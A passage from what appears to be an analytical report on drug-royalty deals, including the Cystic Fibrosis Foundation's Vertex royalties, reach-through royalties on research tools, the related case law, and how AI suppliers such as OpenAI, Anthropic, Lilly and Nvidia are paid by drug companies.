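In return, Vertex agreed to pay royalties on compounds from the research but kept the worldwide rights to them. In its annual filing for 2016, Vertex gave the rates as "single digits to sub-teens" for drugs first made or tested by February 2014, and low to mid-single digits for certain later compounds. The top rate, perhaps 12%, is well above the 8% median that Goodwin found for the highest tier of early-stage contracts in 2025. The foundation may have had more bargaining power than most early funders because few others wanted to pay for this research.

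The FDA approved Kalydeco, the first drug to treat the cause of cystic fibrosis, in 2012. Orkambi followed in 2015, Symdeko in 2018 and Trikafta, which helps far more patients, in 2019. The last three combine two or three active ingredients. To calculate the royalty on a combination, Vertex divides that drug's sales equally among the ingredients and applies each ingredient's royalty rate.

That method seems to be behind a dispute over Vertex's newest cystic fibrosis drug, Alyftrek. Royalty Pharma (2026), the investment firm that now owns the royalties, says it is owed about 8% of sales, but Vertex has paid about 4%. Alyftrek has three ingredients, so at a 12% rate each ingredient that qualifies would add four percentage points. The two sides therefore probably disagree about whether one ingredient qualifies, most likely deutivacaftor, which is Kalydeco's ingredient with some of its hydrogen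 atoms replaced by a heavier form.

Royalty Pharma and Vertex disagree about what Vertex owes, and Royalty Pharma has started the contract's dispute process. They disagree even though the contract ties the royalty to when someone first made or tested a compound, which is much easier to establish than how much an AI model contributed to it.

According to Vertex's 2016 filing, its royalty obligation on each of the main compounds lasts until the patents on that compound expire. Royalty Pharma (2020), however, called the royalties perpetual and "not tied to patent expirations".

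### Selling the royalties

The foundation sold most of its royalty claim before most of the drugs' sales took place. Royalty Pharma paid it $3.3 billion in cash in November 2014, when Kalydeco was the only one of the drugs on the market and Orkambi had finished its main trials. Royalty Pharma borrowed $2.7 billion to fund the purchase, which it called the largest ever of a drug royalty (Royalty Pharma, 2014).

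The foundation was still entitled to half of the royalties on any annual sales above $5.8 billion. Sales were just over $4.0 billion in 2019, so the foundation received nothing from this share that year, but Trikafta had only just launched. In November 2020 Royalty Pharma bought the remaining claim for $575 million, with another $75 million possible later.

The 2014 sale alone returned 22 times the $150 million. Including the $575 million raises the multiple to almost 26, but also including the $75 million the foundation gave Vertex in 2016 lowers it to about 17. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the foundation's total receipts above $4 billion. Royalties collected before 2014 may explain why that is slightly more than the two sales produced.

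The foundation waited 12 years from the Aurora contract to the first approval and more than 14 years to its first royalty sale. If it had paid the whole $150 million in 2000, the 2014 sale would have returned about 24% a year. But it committed about half of the money in 2011, so the return was closer to 40% a year, based on a rough schedule of the payments.

Royalty Pharma appears to have done well too. It received $253 million from the cystic fibrosis drugs in the first quarter of 2026 (Royalty Pharma, 2026) and $194 million in the second (Royalty Pharma, 2026). At that rate, it would take a little over four years to collect what it paid in 2014 and 2020 combined. The foundation gave up this income, but it got money to spend on research immediately and would have kept the $3.3 billion even if the later drugs had failed.

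### How other investments turned out

Vertex was one of many companies the foundation backed. Fielding found that by 2011 the foundation had put about $400 million into 44 projects at 32 companies. Fifteen of the projects had led to human trials and two to products on the market. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* gives an eventual total of $450 million. The two royalty sales alone brought in more than eight times that sum. Without Vertex, the foundation would have spent roughly $300 million with no comparable windfall.

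Other charities' results look much more ordinary. The Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation had funded 33 company projects by 2011, four of which had entered human trials or moved to a later phase. Peter Lomedico, who worked on its partnerships, told Fielding that it had invested in "tons and tons of projects that haven't returned anything". But it took shares in only one case and had no financial target. The other two charities Fielding studied, one of which was the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, did not consider expected returns when choosing projects. The charities' records are therefore only a rough guide to what an investor seeking royalties would earn.

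More recent evidence is limited. Matthew McCoy and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania examined profiles that 130 patient groups had written for a network promoting this approach, and found that only 12% reported investing in for-profit companies. McCoy told Penn LDI that his impression was of "a lot of singles and doubles", meaning modest successes, with nothing on the scale of the Vertex drugs. He also cautioned that nobody knows how many investments have stalled without publicity. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* lists "modest financial returns" and a substantial risk of failure among the drawbacks for charitable investors.

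Press coverage can easily give the opposite impression. *Charities are making big money by acting like venture capitalists* (Wieczner, 2015) opens with the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's royalty sale, the example nearly everyone uses.

### Investors who wait for trial data

Like the foundation, Royalty Pharma invests in drugs for royalties, but it does so as a business rather than a patient charity, and usually much later. It buys existing royalties from universities, charities and small companies. It also helps drug companies pay for late-stage trials and product launches in return for new royalties, according to its description of the business.

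Royalty Pharma's 2025 deals included up to $950 million for a royalty on Amgen's lung cancer drug Imdelltra and $310 million for one on Alnylam's Amvuttra, both already on sale (Royalty Pharma, 2025). The company also agreed to provide up to $300 million for obexelimab, an immune-system drug that Zenas BioPharma was testing in Phase III.

Roche sells Evrysdi, an oral treatment for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, and owed a royalty on it to PTC Therapeutics, which had helped discover the drug. In December 2025, Royalty Pharma bought the last part of PTC's royalty for $240 million upfront and up to $60 million more in sales milestones. The FDA had approved Evrysdi in 2020, so Royalty Pharma had five years of sales to study.

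Goodwin (2026), which advised Royalty Pharma, reported that the full royalty is 8% on annual sales up to $500 million, 11% on the next $500 million, 14% on the next $1 billion and 16% on anything above $2 billion. Evrysdi's 2024 sales were about $1.9 billion, according to Royalty Pharma (2025). On those sales:

- the first $500 million yields $40 million
- the next $500 million yields $55 million
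- the last $900 million yields $126 million

The 2024 royalty totals $221 million, or 11.6% of sales. Royalty Pharma paid $240 million for only the last part of this royalty. If that part was a tenth of the whole, it would have earned about $22 million in 2024, so Royalty Pharma paid roughly 11 years of that income upfront. A buyer would be unlikely to pay that much for a drug that might still fail its trials.

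Royalty Pharma took more risk on daraxonrasib, Revolution Medicines' drug for pancreatic cancer. It had the drug in its portfolio by autumn 2025, before the drug succeeded in Phase III. The FDA approved daraxonrasib in August 2026, a month after Revolution completed its application (Wu, 2026, *Revolution drug heralded as a pancreatic cancer breakthrough cleared by FDA*). Royalty Pharma could have lost its money if the trial had failed, but it waited much less time than the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation to find out whether its investment would succeed.

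Large companies sometimes seek this kind of funding too. In early 2026 Royalty Pharma agreed to help fund trials at Johnson & Johnson and at Teva, an Israeli drug maker. Both could presumably have found the money elsewhere, so they probably wanted to share the risk of an expensive trial.

### Cash compared with AI credits

In the cystic fibrosis project, the foundation paid Aurora a fee for access to its screening robots, much as customers pay OpenAI for access to its models, and took the risk that the search would find nothing. Under Altman's subsidy, OpenAI would be both the supplier and the investor.

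OpenAI's contribution would also be less flexible than the foundation's. Free use of a screening system would have suited the project in 2000, when it needed to find a compound. By 2011 Vertex needed to test its compounds in people, and the foundation could put its cash towards that. A company can use AI to help plan a trial or draft an application to the regulator, but it cannot use AI credits (prepaid use of a supplier's models) to pay hospitals or manufacture doses. A small company with plenty of credits but no cash would still have to sell shares or another royalty to pay for its trials.

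Credits have an advantage for the supplier because they usually cost it less than their list price. Suppose OpenAI gives a drug company AI use that has a list price of $20 million but costs OpenAI $8 million to supply. If the royalty brings in $40 million, OpenAI receives five times what it spent. An investor who paid $20 million in cash for the same royalty would only double its money. The advantage shrinks when computing is scarce and the credits displace paid use.

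The drug company may also value the credits below list price. If it would have spent only $5 million of its own money on AI, the additional credits might be helpful but would be worth less to it than cash. If it values the $20 million package at $12 million, both sides could still gain from a deal, because the package costs OpenAI only $8 million. But the company should offer a smaller royalty than it would give a cash investor for $20 million, and OpenAI might find that hard to accept if it negotiated from list prices.

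OpenAI would find credits easier to monitor than cash. Fielding noted that charities can struggle to check whether a company has spent a grant on the agreed work. A company can't use AI credits to pay rent, and OpenAI would know how much credit the company had used, although not necessarily for which drug. OpenAI could also release the credits in stages, as the foundation did with its 2011 funding, which depended partly on Vertex meeting milestones.

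Some of the foundation's contracts also protected it with an "interruption clause." If a company could no longer support itself, the project returned to the foundation, which could look for someone else to continue it. OpenAI could ask for the same right, but it would probably need a partner to revive an abandoned drug. The foundation had scientific advisers, a trial network and close ties to patients to help it do this.

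## Royalties on drugs found with someone else's research tool

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation earned its royalties by paying for research. Some owners of laboratory tools have asked for a share of drug sales just because scientists used the tool during the research, even though the drug does not contain it. Lawyers call this a reach-through royalty. Researchers and companies resisted several of these demands in the 1980s and 1990s. Drug companies now routinely pay such royalties to firms that find antibodies, but those firms supply the molecule that becomes the drug.

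An AI model counts as a research tool under the usual definition, which Clift quotes in *Research Tool Patenting*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, uses this definition, which includes databases and computer software as well as cell lines and laboratory machines.

The commercial argument for a reach-through royalty resembles Altman's argument for a subsidy. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, a small biotechnology company may not be able to afford an upfront fee, and a large one may not want to pay much for a tool that might find nothing. A royalty lets both delay payment until a drug brings in revenue.

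### Demands that researchers refused

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times. Cetus, the Californian company that invented it in 1983, at first asked for royalties on products that licensees developed with its help. Companies objected, since PCR was becoming a routine step in almost any genetic research. The Swiss drug maker Roche bought the patents in 1991 for $300 million and dropped the demand. Instead, it charged for the enzymes, the machines and the right to sell diagnostic tests.

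Stanford University had more success with gene splicing, the technique for putting a gene from one organism into another. It kept its licences cheap, and they had brought in $139 million by February 1995, according to a case study from the National Academies. Part of that money came from royalties set at a small percentage of product sales. But a company that makes insulin in bacteria relies on gene splicing for every batch, so there was little doubt about who owed what. Gene splicing also had no substitute at the time, whereas a drug company that dislikes OpenAI's terms can use Anthropic's or Google's models.

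The chemical company DuPont made the most unpopular demands. It controlled patents on Cre-lox, a method for switching off a gene in only some of a mouse's tissues, and on OncoMouse, a mouse that Harvard scientists had engineered to develop cancer. DuPont wanted rights to whatever scientists discovered with these tools. It also wanted to limit how laboratories shared their mice and to see papers before publication. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, and several universities rejected the terms for Cre-lox.

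An NIH working group on research tools found that owners and users increasingly failed to agree on fair terms, or took so long to agree that the tools did not reach the scientists who wanted them. In August 1998 Varmus announced a compromise with DuPont. Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* reported that scientists at NIH, and those it funded elsewhere, could use Cre-lox, while DuPont could still charge for commercial uses. A similar agreement for the cancer mouse followed in 1999, and NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* presents it as a continuation of the first.

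That December, NIH (1999) published guidelines for its grant recipients. It encouraged them to share tools developed with its money without asking for royalties on the final product, even when the user was a company. It also told them not to sign away ownership of their own discoveries to get a tool. The guidelines applied only to grant recipients, so two companies could still agree on any royalty.

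The arguments with DuPont went on for several more years. DuPont asked the University of California to pay for OncoMouse, and the university offered to take a licence on the same free terms as NIH. *Managing Innovation* reports that NIH told DuPont in October 2003 that the university's position was consistent with the 1999 agreement. It concluded that DuPont might struggle after that to collect royalties from any non-profit cancer laboratory.

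DuPont's claims also deterred companies. Lewis Chodosh of the University of Pennsylvania had engineered mice in which he could control the spread of cancer, and he offered to test a company's approved cancer drug in them. He said in The Vindicator's *Cancer research clashes with commerce over mice* that the company declined because it feared a patent dispute with DuPont. If a drug company thought that one conversation with a chatbot might give the chatbot's maker a share of its next medicine, it would probably tell its chemists not to use it.

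Royalties on general tools also add up. According to *Patenting Biomedical Research Tools* (2004), scientists may use various combinations of tools to find, develop and test one drug. Each owner's demand might be reasonable on its own, but ten owners who each took 2% would together take a fifth of the drug's sales, before anyone had paid the company that designed it.

### Antibody firms that do collect royalties

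Antibodies are proteins the immune system makes to stick to a specific target, such as part of a virus. Drug companies sell many of them as medicines, and often pay a specialist firm to find the first version. The specialist usually receives research fees and milestone payments as well as a royalty. The table shows the usual royalties at three of these firms, as described by the firms or their partners.

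| Supplier | Where its antibodies come from | Usual royalty |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAb | Rats, mice and chickens engineered to make human antibodies | Low to mid single digits |
| Adimab | Large collections of human antibodies grown in yeast | Low to mid single digits |
| AbCellera | Single immune cells, taken from animals or patients and screened at high speed | Low to mid single digits |

These rates are around or a little below Goodwin's median of 4.5% for the lowest tier of early-stage contracts.

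AbCellera, a Canadian company, did far better than this with Eli Lilly's COVID-19 antibodies. In early 2020 it screened immune cells from a recovered patient and found the antibody that Lilly developed as bamlanivimab. Lilly agreed to pay royalties in the low to mid-teens percent on the first $125 million of sales, and in the mid-teens to mid-twenties percent on sales above that. AbCellera reported royalties of about $198 million for 2020, $327 million for 2021 and $443 million for 2022, a total of roughly $970 million. The 2022 royalties came mostly from bebtelovimab, a second antibody it found for Lilly.

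Royalties on ordinary drugs don't arrive that quickly. The FDA authorised bamlanivimab for emergency use in November 2020, about nine months after the search began, and governments bought it in bulk. The income ended abruptly after new variants of the virus escaped the antibodies. The FDA withdrew its last authorisation for them in November 2022, and AbCellera's total revenue fell from $485 million that year to $38 million the next.

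*Ares Trading S.A. v. Dyax Corp* (2024), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, describes one of these arrangements in unusual detail. Ares, a subsidiary of Merck KGaA, wanted an antibody that would block PD-L1, a protein that shields cancer cells from the immune system. It sent PD-L1 to Dyax, which screened it against a huge collection of antibody fragments carried on viruses. Dyax found 167 fragments that stuck to the protein, and Ares developed one of them into the cancer drug Bavencio.

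Ares owes Dyax a percentage of sales of any medicine that contains an antibody Dyax found and delivered, or that was developed or made using one. Ares had chosen one fragment from Dyax's list of 167, and the drug could be traced back to it, so nobody had to estimate how much Dyax had contributed. OmniAb, Adimab and AbCellera can each also point to a specific molecule that came from their own animals, collection or screen.

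A drug company could not have obtained that molecule by reading about the method. DuPont, by contrast, supplied a mouse in which scientists tested molecules they had found elsewhere. OpenAI would resemble Dyax if its model proposed a drug's structure, but would be closer to DuPont if the model helped a biologist interpret an experiment.

Owners of data can also get a share if they join in the research. In 2018, GSK bought $300 million of stock in the genetic-testing company 23andMe, and the two agreed to use 23andMe's customer data to find drug targets and to split costs and profits. 23andMe contributed its scientists' work on the targets as well as the data. It later chose a royalty on one cancer drug instead of continuing to pay half the costs.

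### What American law allows

Without a contract, the owner of a patented research method has almost no claim on drugs found with it. Housey Pharmaceuticals had patents on a way of screening for compounds that block or activate a protein. It accused the German company Bayer of infringing them, partly by importing drugs Bayer had identified with the method abroad. American law forbids importing a product "made by" a patented process. In 2003 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled that finding a drug is not the same as making it, so Bayer could sell a drug found by screening abroad without infringing Housey's patents.

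A tool's owner can ask for a royalty by contract instead, within limits. In *Zenith v. Hazeltine* (1969), Hazeltine wanted royalties on every television and radio Zenith sold, including those that didn't use its patents. The Supreme Court held that a patent owner commits patent misuse if it will grant a licence only on such terms, and a court may then refuse to enforce the patent. But the two sides are free to agree on a royalty on all sales because it is easier to calculate. Bayer also accused Housey of misuse, but lost because Housey had been willing to discuss other ways of paying.

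Patent law also limits how long some royalties can last. In *Brulotte v. Thys* (1964), farmers had to pay each season to use a hop-picking machine, even after the patents on its parts had expired. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the payments due after expiry. It kept the rule in *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), which concerned a 3% royalty on a Spider-Man toy. Parties can still spread payment for use before the patents expire over later years, or agree to a royalty that runs until the last of several patents expires.

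Ares tried to use the *Brulotte* rule against Dyax, arguing that it was paying for expired patents. Dyax's screening depended partly on patents it had licensed from Cambridge Antibody Technology, and the last of those expired in 2018. Bavencio had gone on sale in 2017, and Ares had agreed to pay for at least ten years from the first sale in each country.

The Third Circuit disagreed. It held that *Brulotte* applies only when a royalty is calculated from an activity that requires using the invention after its patent has expired. The farmers in *Brulotte* had to use the patented inventions whenever they picked hops with the machine. Ares can make and sell Bavencio without screening anything, so where the drug was first sold in 2017, it must keep paying royalties into 2027. Many contracts avoid the question by lowering the royalty once the patents expire, but the law firm Freshfields noted that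 the court allowed the full rate to continue.

The *Housey* decision is the main obstacle for OpenAI. OpenAI could patent a way of training or running a model, but a drug company would not infringe that patent by selling a pill designed with the model's help. OpenAI would have to rely on the customer's promise to pay.

OpenAI should find the misuse rule easy to satisfy. It controls access to its models mostly by running them on its own computers and relies little on patents, and customers can pay ordinary prices instead of a royalty. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says published prices for its biology model would apply from 5 October 2026. A drug company that could pay those prices but chose a royalty would find it hard to argue that OpenAI had forced it to accept one.

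A royalty that outlasted OpenAI's patents would also probably be valid, since selling a drug does not involve running a language model. The Third Circuit's decision binds federal courts in only a few states, including Delaware, and a court in California could disagree. The risk would be greater if OpenAI also licensed the partner a patent on the drug itself and the royalty outlasted that patent, because every later sale would still use the invention it had covered. A cautious drafter would state the payment for the AI work separately from the payment for any patent.

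### Who owns what the model produces

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business terms, the customer "owns all Output" and OpenAI transfers to the customer any rights it might have in that output. The version dated 1 January 2026 has the same clause, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to the terms and last checked them in October. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, adds rules for particular products but no claim on customers' discoveries. Schrödinger's ordinary software customers, who pay only a fee, are in much the same position.

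If a model suggests a molecule, the customer owns the text of the suggestion but still needs a human inventor to get an American patent on the molecule. In its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the US Patent and Trademark Office compared AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. It said they may generate ideas but remain tools, and that examiners should reject any application that names an AI system as an inventor.

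The test is conception, meaning that a person had a definite idea of the complete invention in mind, not just a general goal or a research plan. If several people worked on the invention, each inventor must have made a significant contribution beyond explaining what the field already knew. The guidance replaced a 2024 version that applied this joint-inventor test to people working with AI. The office now uses the joint-inventor test only to compare one person's contribution with another's.

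OpenAI therefore cannot get a share of a drug patent through its model. It might get one if an OpenAI scientist helped conceive the molecule. In the United States, each co-owner of a patent can normally use or license it without the others' permission, so a drug company would almost certainly require OpenAI to sign over any such rights before the work began.

Dyax similarly argued that one of its scientists should be named as an inventor on the patent covering Bavencio, but the trial court decided that it had not proved this. The decision did not affect Dyax's royalty, which depended only on whether Dyax had found and delivered the fragment. OpenAI could likewise earn a royalty without being an inventor if the contract set some other test.

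The inventorship rules create a problem for any test based on how much the AI did. Insilico's lung drug rentosertib has entered Phase III, and its American patents name only people as inventors. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explained that a rival could cite Insilico's public descriptions of its AI's role to argue that the AI, rather than the named inventors, conceived the molecule. If a court agreed, there might be no human inventor to name instead. Steptoe took no position on whether the patents have this weakness.

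If OpenAI kept records showing that its model had proposed a molecule before any chemist thought of it, those records would be excellent evidence for a royalty. They would also help a generic manufacturer challenge the patent. If the challenge succeeded, cheap copies could take most of the sales on which OpenAI earned its percentage. The royalty might not disappear at once, because the FDA gives new drugs some protection from copies even without a patent, typically five years for a pill and twelve for an antibody. OpenAI and the drugmaker would still have good reason not to describe the model as the drug's inventor.

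Lawyers disagree about how well the current rules fit this kind of work. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* argues that the guidance is clear when one person uses AI as a tool, but doesn't cover large teams or differences between models. *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), a law review article, argues that companies should be able to apply for a patent without naming an inventor. That would remove the problem, but current law doesn't allow it.

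### What a royalty contract would have to settle

OpenAI would need to negotiate a contract with each partner, as Weil said when he assured individual users that any such deal would not affect them. The standard agreement allows for negotiated terms. In the version for US government customers, approved in April 2026, a customer's order form overrides the general terms where the two conflict. A drug company's order form could in principle include a royalty, although a term this important would more likely have its own contract.

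The contract would first have to say which uses of the model require a royalty. For example, a company might use OpenAI's model to choose a target and a rival's model to design the first molecule, then have its own chemists improve it. The table shows how four possible rules would treat the resulting drug.

| What triggers the royalty | Does the company owe OpenAI? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
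| Any use of OpenAI's model in the programme | Yes | Covers trivial uses, such as summarising a paper |
| The drug is a molecule the model proposed | No | The company can avoid paying by making a small change |
| The drug is that molecule or a close relative | No | Ignores help with choosing the target |
| The drug acts on a target named in the contract | Yes | The company pays even if the model was no help |

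The last rule looks the most practical. A drug's target is usually public by the time the drug is on sale, so the rule is easy to check, and nobody has to show who thought of what. Dyax's deal worked partly this way, since Dyax needed a separate licence from Cambridge Antibody Technology for each target. The drug company would presumably want a lower rate in return for risking payment for useless work. It would also want a time limit, so that it owed nothing for a new search on the same target ten years later.

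If the partners preferred to pay only for molecules the model had proposed, they would have to prove where each one came from. They could store every structure the model suggested, with its date, in an archive held by a third party, who would look for a match when the company chose a drug candidate. This would work well for molecular designs but badly for much of what a language model does, because there is no structure to match when its output is a better experiment or gives a chemist a reason to drop a bad idea.

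OpenAI's usual privacy promises would also make it harder to prove that a royalty was owed. It has agreed to use business customers' content only for limited purposes, such as providing the service and preventing abuse, so it could not search a partner's conversations for signs of a valuable drug unless the partner agreed. It also promises to delete that content within 30 days of the contract ending, with a few exceptions, but a drug might go on sale a decade later. The royalty contract would have to let OpenAI keep the evidence for much longer, and a drug company may not want a supplier to hold years of its research plans.

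The rule about later molecules also needs careful wording, because the first version of a drug is rarely the one sold. Ares, for example, had to turn a fragment into a complete antibody. Dyax's contract protected it by covering any product whose development had used one of its antibodies, even if the final drug looked different. For a small molecule, the partners could define a family by its chemical core, much as patents do. One of Insilico's patents claims a group of related compounds that includes rentosertib. But if a chemist replaced the core and kept only the general idea, the partners would probably disagree about whether the royalty applied.

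Exclusivity could be a harder problem for OpenAI than for an antibody firm. OpenAI warns business customers that other users may receive similar output. A drug company would be unhappy to pay 5% of sales for a molecule that a competitor had got from the same model for a few dollars. Antibody firms can agree not to screen a target for anyone else. OpenAI could promise not to sign another royalty deal for a target such as PD-L1, but it could hardly stop its other customers from asking about it.

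Finally, the partners would have to decide how to handle royalties when several models contribute. Splitting one royalty equally among them, as Vertex does with the ingredients of a combination drug, would be simple but easy to abuse. If OpenAI were due 4% and the company briefly consulted three other models, OpenAI's share would fall to 1%.

Many drug licences instead let the company selling the drug subtract part of the royalties it owes others from the royalty it pays the licensor. If the company could subtract half of any other royalty, and it owed a second AI supplier 2% of sales, OpenAI's 4% would fall to 3%. A minimum rate, perhaps 2%, would protect OpenAI if the other royalties were larger. If the second supplier charged a fee instead of a royalty, the company would have nothing to subtract, so OpenAI could collect its full 4% on a drug that a competitor's model had mostly designed.

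## AI suppliers paid in fees, data or shares

A drug company can avoid these negotiations by choosing a supplier that doesn't ask for a royalty. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, sells its Claude models to several large drug companies. Eli Lilly lends models to smaller companies in return for data, and Nvidia and OpenAI have each taken shares in a business that uses their technology. None of them is known to receive a royalty on a customer's drug. Anthropic also seeks to earn money from medicines by developing its own.

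### Paying a fee

Quartz reported that Bristol Myers Squibb agreed in 2026 to give more than 30,000 employees access to Claude. The company already used Claude to write regulatory reports from its trial data and was looking at further uses in research, manufacturing and sales. Quartz's report mentions no price, royalty or claim on the company's drugs.

If Anthropic charged an average of $1,000 a year for each employee, it would receive about $30 million a year. The real figure could be very different, since heavy users often cost extra. A 5% royalty would bring in the same amount from a drug with annual sales of $600 million, but only if the drug reached the market. Anthropic gets its fee whether or not any of the company's experimental drugs succeed.

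Novo Nordisk, which had signed with OpenAI in April, announced a collaboration with Anthropic on 16 September. Jensen (2026), in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*, reported that the first project would test Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers, on selected tasks. Novo also planned to use Anthropic's models to write software. Novo disclosed no financial details, so a royalty is possible but would be an odd way to pay for such a test.

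Under Anthropic's standard business terms, the customer owns what Claude produces. OpenAI's standard business terms give customers the same ownership of its models' output. A large customer can negotiate different terms but would have little reason to ask for less favorable ones.

Some specialist firms advertise that they charge no royalties. Cradle, a European company, makes AI software for improving proteins, including antibodies. A customer uploads laboratory measurements of a protein, and the software suggests changes to its sequence. The customer makes and tests the new versions, then uploads the results for another round. Cradle charges for the software and has advertised that customers keep the rights to their proteins and owe it no royalties. Novo Nordisk and Johnson & Johnson have been customers.

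Cradle chose to charge a fee, even though it would find it easier than OpenAI to prove that its software had contributed to a drug. The partners could compare the drug's sequence with the ones the software had suggested. Antibody firms such as Adimab do collect royalties, but they usually find the first antibody themselves, while Cradle's customers often start with their own protein.

### Paying with data

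Lilly launched TuneLab in September 2025 to give selected biotechnology companies access to some of its AI models. The models predict properties such as how quickly the body clears a molecule and whether it is likely to be toxic. Lilly trained them on data from its experiments with hundreds of thousands of molecules, and said the data had cost more than $1 billion to produce. In return for access, the biotechnology companies contribute training data.

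They do this through federated learning. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's internal settings. A central system combines the companies' changes into an improved model, which Lilly gets without receiving the other companies' molecules. Each company keeps its own drugs, and Lilly announced no royalty or option on them.

Lilly benefits even when a partner's drug fails. A toxic molecule will never earn a royalty, but its test result may improve a model as much as a success would. Failures may even be more useful, since companies seldom publish them. Lilly also benefits soon after the experiment, rather than a decade or more later.

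OpenAI could offer a similar exchange but would probably gain less. Lilly can use a better toxicity model on its own drugs, whereas OpenAI would have to sell the improvement to other customers, some of whom compete with the company that supplied the data. OpenAI would also need permission, because it doesn't normally train its models on business customers' data. Incyte let Genesis train on its data, but it also bought shares in Genesis, so it stood to gain if the model improved.

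TuneLab offers a small company useful predictions, but the company still has to pay for any large search and all its laboratory work. It would therefore not replace the vast computing projects that Altman described.

### Paying with shares

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, invested $50 million in Recursion in July 2023, buying about 7.7 million new shares at $6.49 each. Recursion planned to train its models on Nvidia's cloud computing service, and Nvidia could offer those models to other companies through BioNeMo, its drug-discovery software. The companies announced no royalty for Nvidia on Recursion's drugs.

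Recursion's share price rose by more than three-quarters on the day of the announcement. Nvidia sold its entire stake in the last quarter of 2025, probably for somewhat less than it had paid, but by then it had also earned money from Recursion as a customer. Recursion's second supercomputer uses 504 Nvidia chips, which would have cost about $15 million at $30,000 each, a rough market price at the time. A supplier that gains a customer this way can do reasonably well even if the shares lose value.

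Nvidia went further in January 2026, when it and Lilly said they would invest up to $1 billion over five years in staff and computing for a joint research laboratory. This resembles Altman's idea of covering AI costs "in partnership with the drug company", but again Nvidia announced no royalty. Nvidia can expect to sell more chips if drug companies use more computing, so it may not need a share of Lilly's drugs to justify the expense.

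OpenAI paid no cash for its stake in Thrive Holdings, which was announced in December 2025. Instead, it agreed to supply its technology to the accounting and IT companies that Thrive owns, and to place researchers and engineers in them. According to press reports at the time, the stake would grow if those companies did well.

OpenAI has already worked for a share of a customer's success at Thrive Holdings, much as Schrödinger supplied software and scientists to Nimbus for shares. But this is much easier in accounting than in drug discovery. If AI helps an accounting firm handle more clients, profits may rise within a year, while a drug company might not know for ten years whether the AI had helped. Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI, also set up Thrive Holdings, so the two sides may have reached terms that an unrelated company would refuse.

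| Arrangement | What the supplier gives | What the supplier gets | Who owns any resulting drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Bristol Myers Squibb | Claude for more than 30,000 staff | Presumably a fee; amount not public | Bristol Myers Squibb, under Anthropic's standard terms |
| Anthropic–Novo Nordisk | Claude Science and other models | Not public | Novo Nordisk, under Anthropic's standard terms |
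| Cradle | Protein-design software | A fee | The customer |
| Lilly TuneLab | Models trained on Lilly's data | Training data | The biotechnology company |
| Nvidia–Recursion | $50 million | Shares, since sold | Recursion or its partners |
| OpenAI–Thrive Holdings | Staff and technology | Shares | Not applicable; Thrive runs service companies |

### Anthropic's own drugs

Anthropic bought its first biotechnology company, Coefficient Bio, in April 2026. Coefficient made AI models for biology, was about eight months old and had fewer than ten employees. Anthropic paid more than $400 million in shares, according to an investor's letter described in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026). BioSpace reported that Coefficient's two scientific founders had worked on machine learning at Genentech.

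Coefficient had not disclosed any drugs of its own, so Anthropic seems to have been paying mainly for people and technology. It paid more than twice the value Recursion had assigned to Exscientia's AI platform in its accounts. That difference depends as much on how investors valued Anthropic's shares in 2026 as on Coefficient itself.

In July Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, which had drug programmes. Mithril's only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger, and its backers included Atlas Venture, which founded Nimbus with Schrödinger. Eleven outside laboratories ran the experiments, while Claude helped Tranbarger with contracts, schedules and data. Anthropic had not disclosed the price, according to 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026).

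Mithril was working on two rare muscular dystrophies that appear in childhood. In both, muscle cells lose their connection to the tissue around them and become damaged. Mithril designed antibodies that attach to both the cell and the surrounding tissue to restore the connection. In an early experiment on one of the diseases, mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died, compared with one on the highest dose, but with so few animals the difference in deaths could be due to chance.

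Anthropic could start human trials at the end of 2028 if the results stay good. At the average pace of trials and review given earlier, the first drug would then reach the market in about 2036, though trials in rare diseases are sometimes smaller and faster. At average success rates, two candidates entering nonclinical tests have about a 9% chance of producing at least one approved drug.

Since Anthropic bought the whole company, it presumably controls both programmes, although it may have promised Mithril's former owners further payments if a drug succeeds. It could sell an approved drug itself and keep all the profit, but it would first have to pay for the trials. Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates of average cash costs add up to about $132 million for a drug that gets through every stage, including nonclinical tests and FDA review.

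Anthropic could also license a drug to a larger company after the first trials, much as Insilico licensed its molecules to Lilly. It could then ask for a higher royalty than an early discovery earns. Nobody would have to work out how much Claude had contributed, because Anthropic would own the molecule. In that sense, Anthropic may be closer to earning a drug royalty than OpenAI, though it has said less about wanting one.

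Anthropic has also built a biology laboratory near San Francisco. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, compared its mix of internal and outside experiments to a typical biotechnology company's, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a copy of a Reuters story. A spokesperson later said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, so its role in the Mithril programmes is unclear.

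Drug companies may not like buying AI from a company that develops medicines. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* raised this concern, but noted that Anthropic might concentrate on diseases that large drug companies neglect. The two muscular dystrophies fit that description. A supplier that took a royalty would have less conflict with its customer, because it would want the customer's drug to sell well. OpenAI could use this argument for its royalty idea if Anthropic's programmes began to compete with those of Anthropic's customers.

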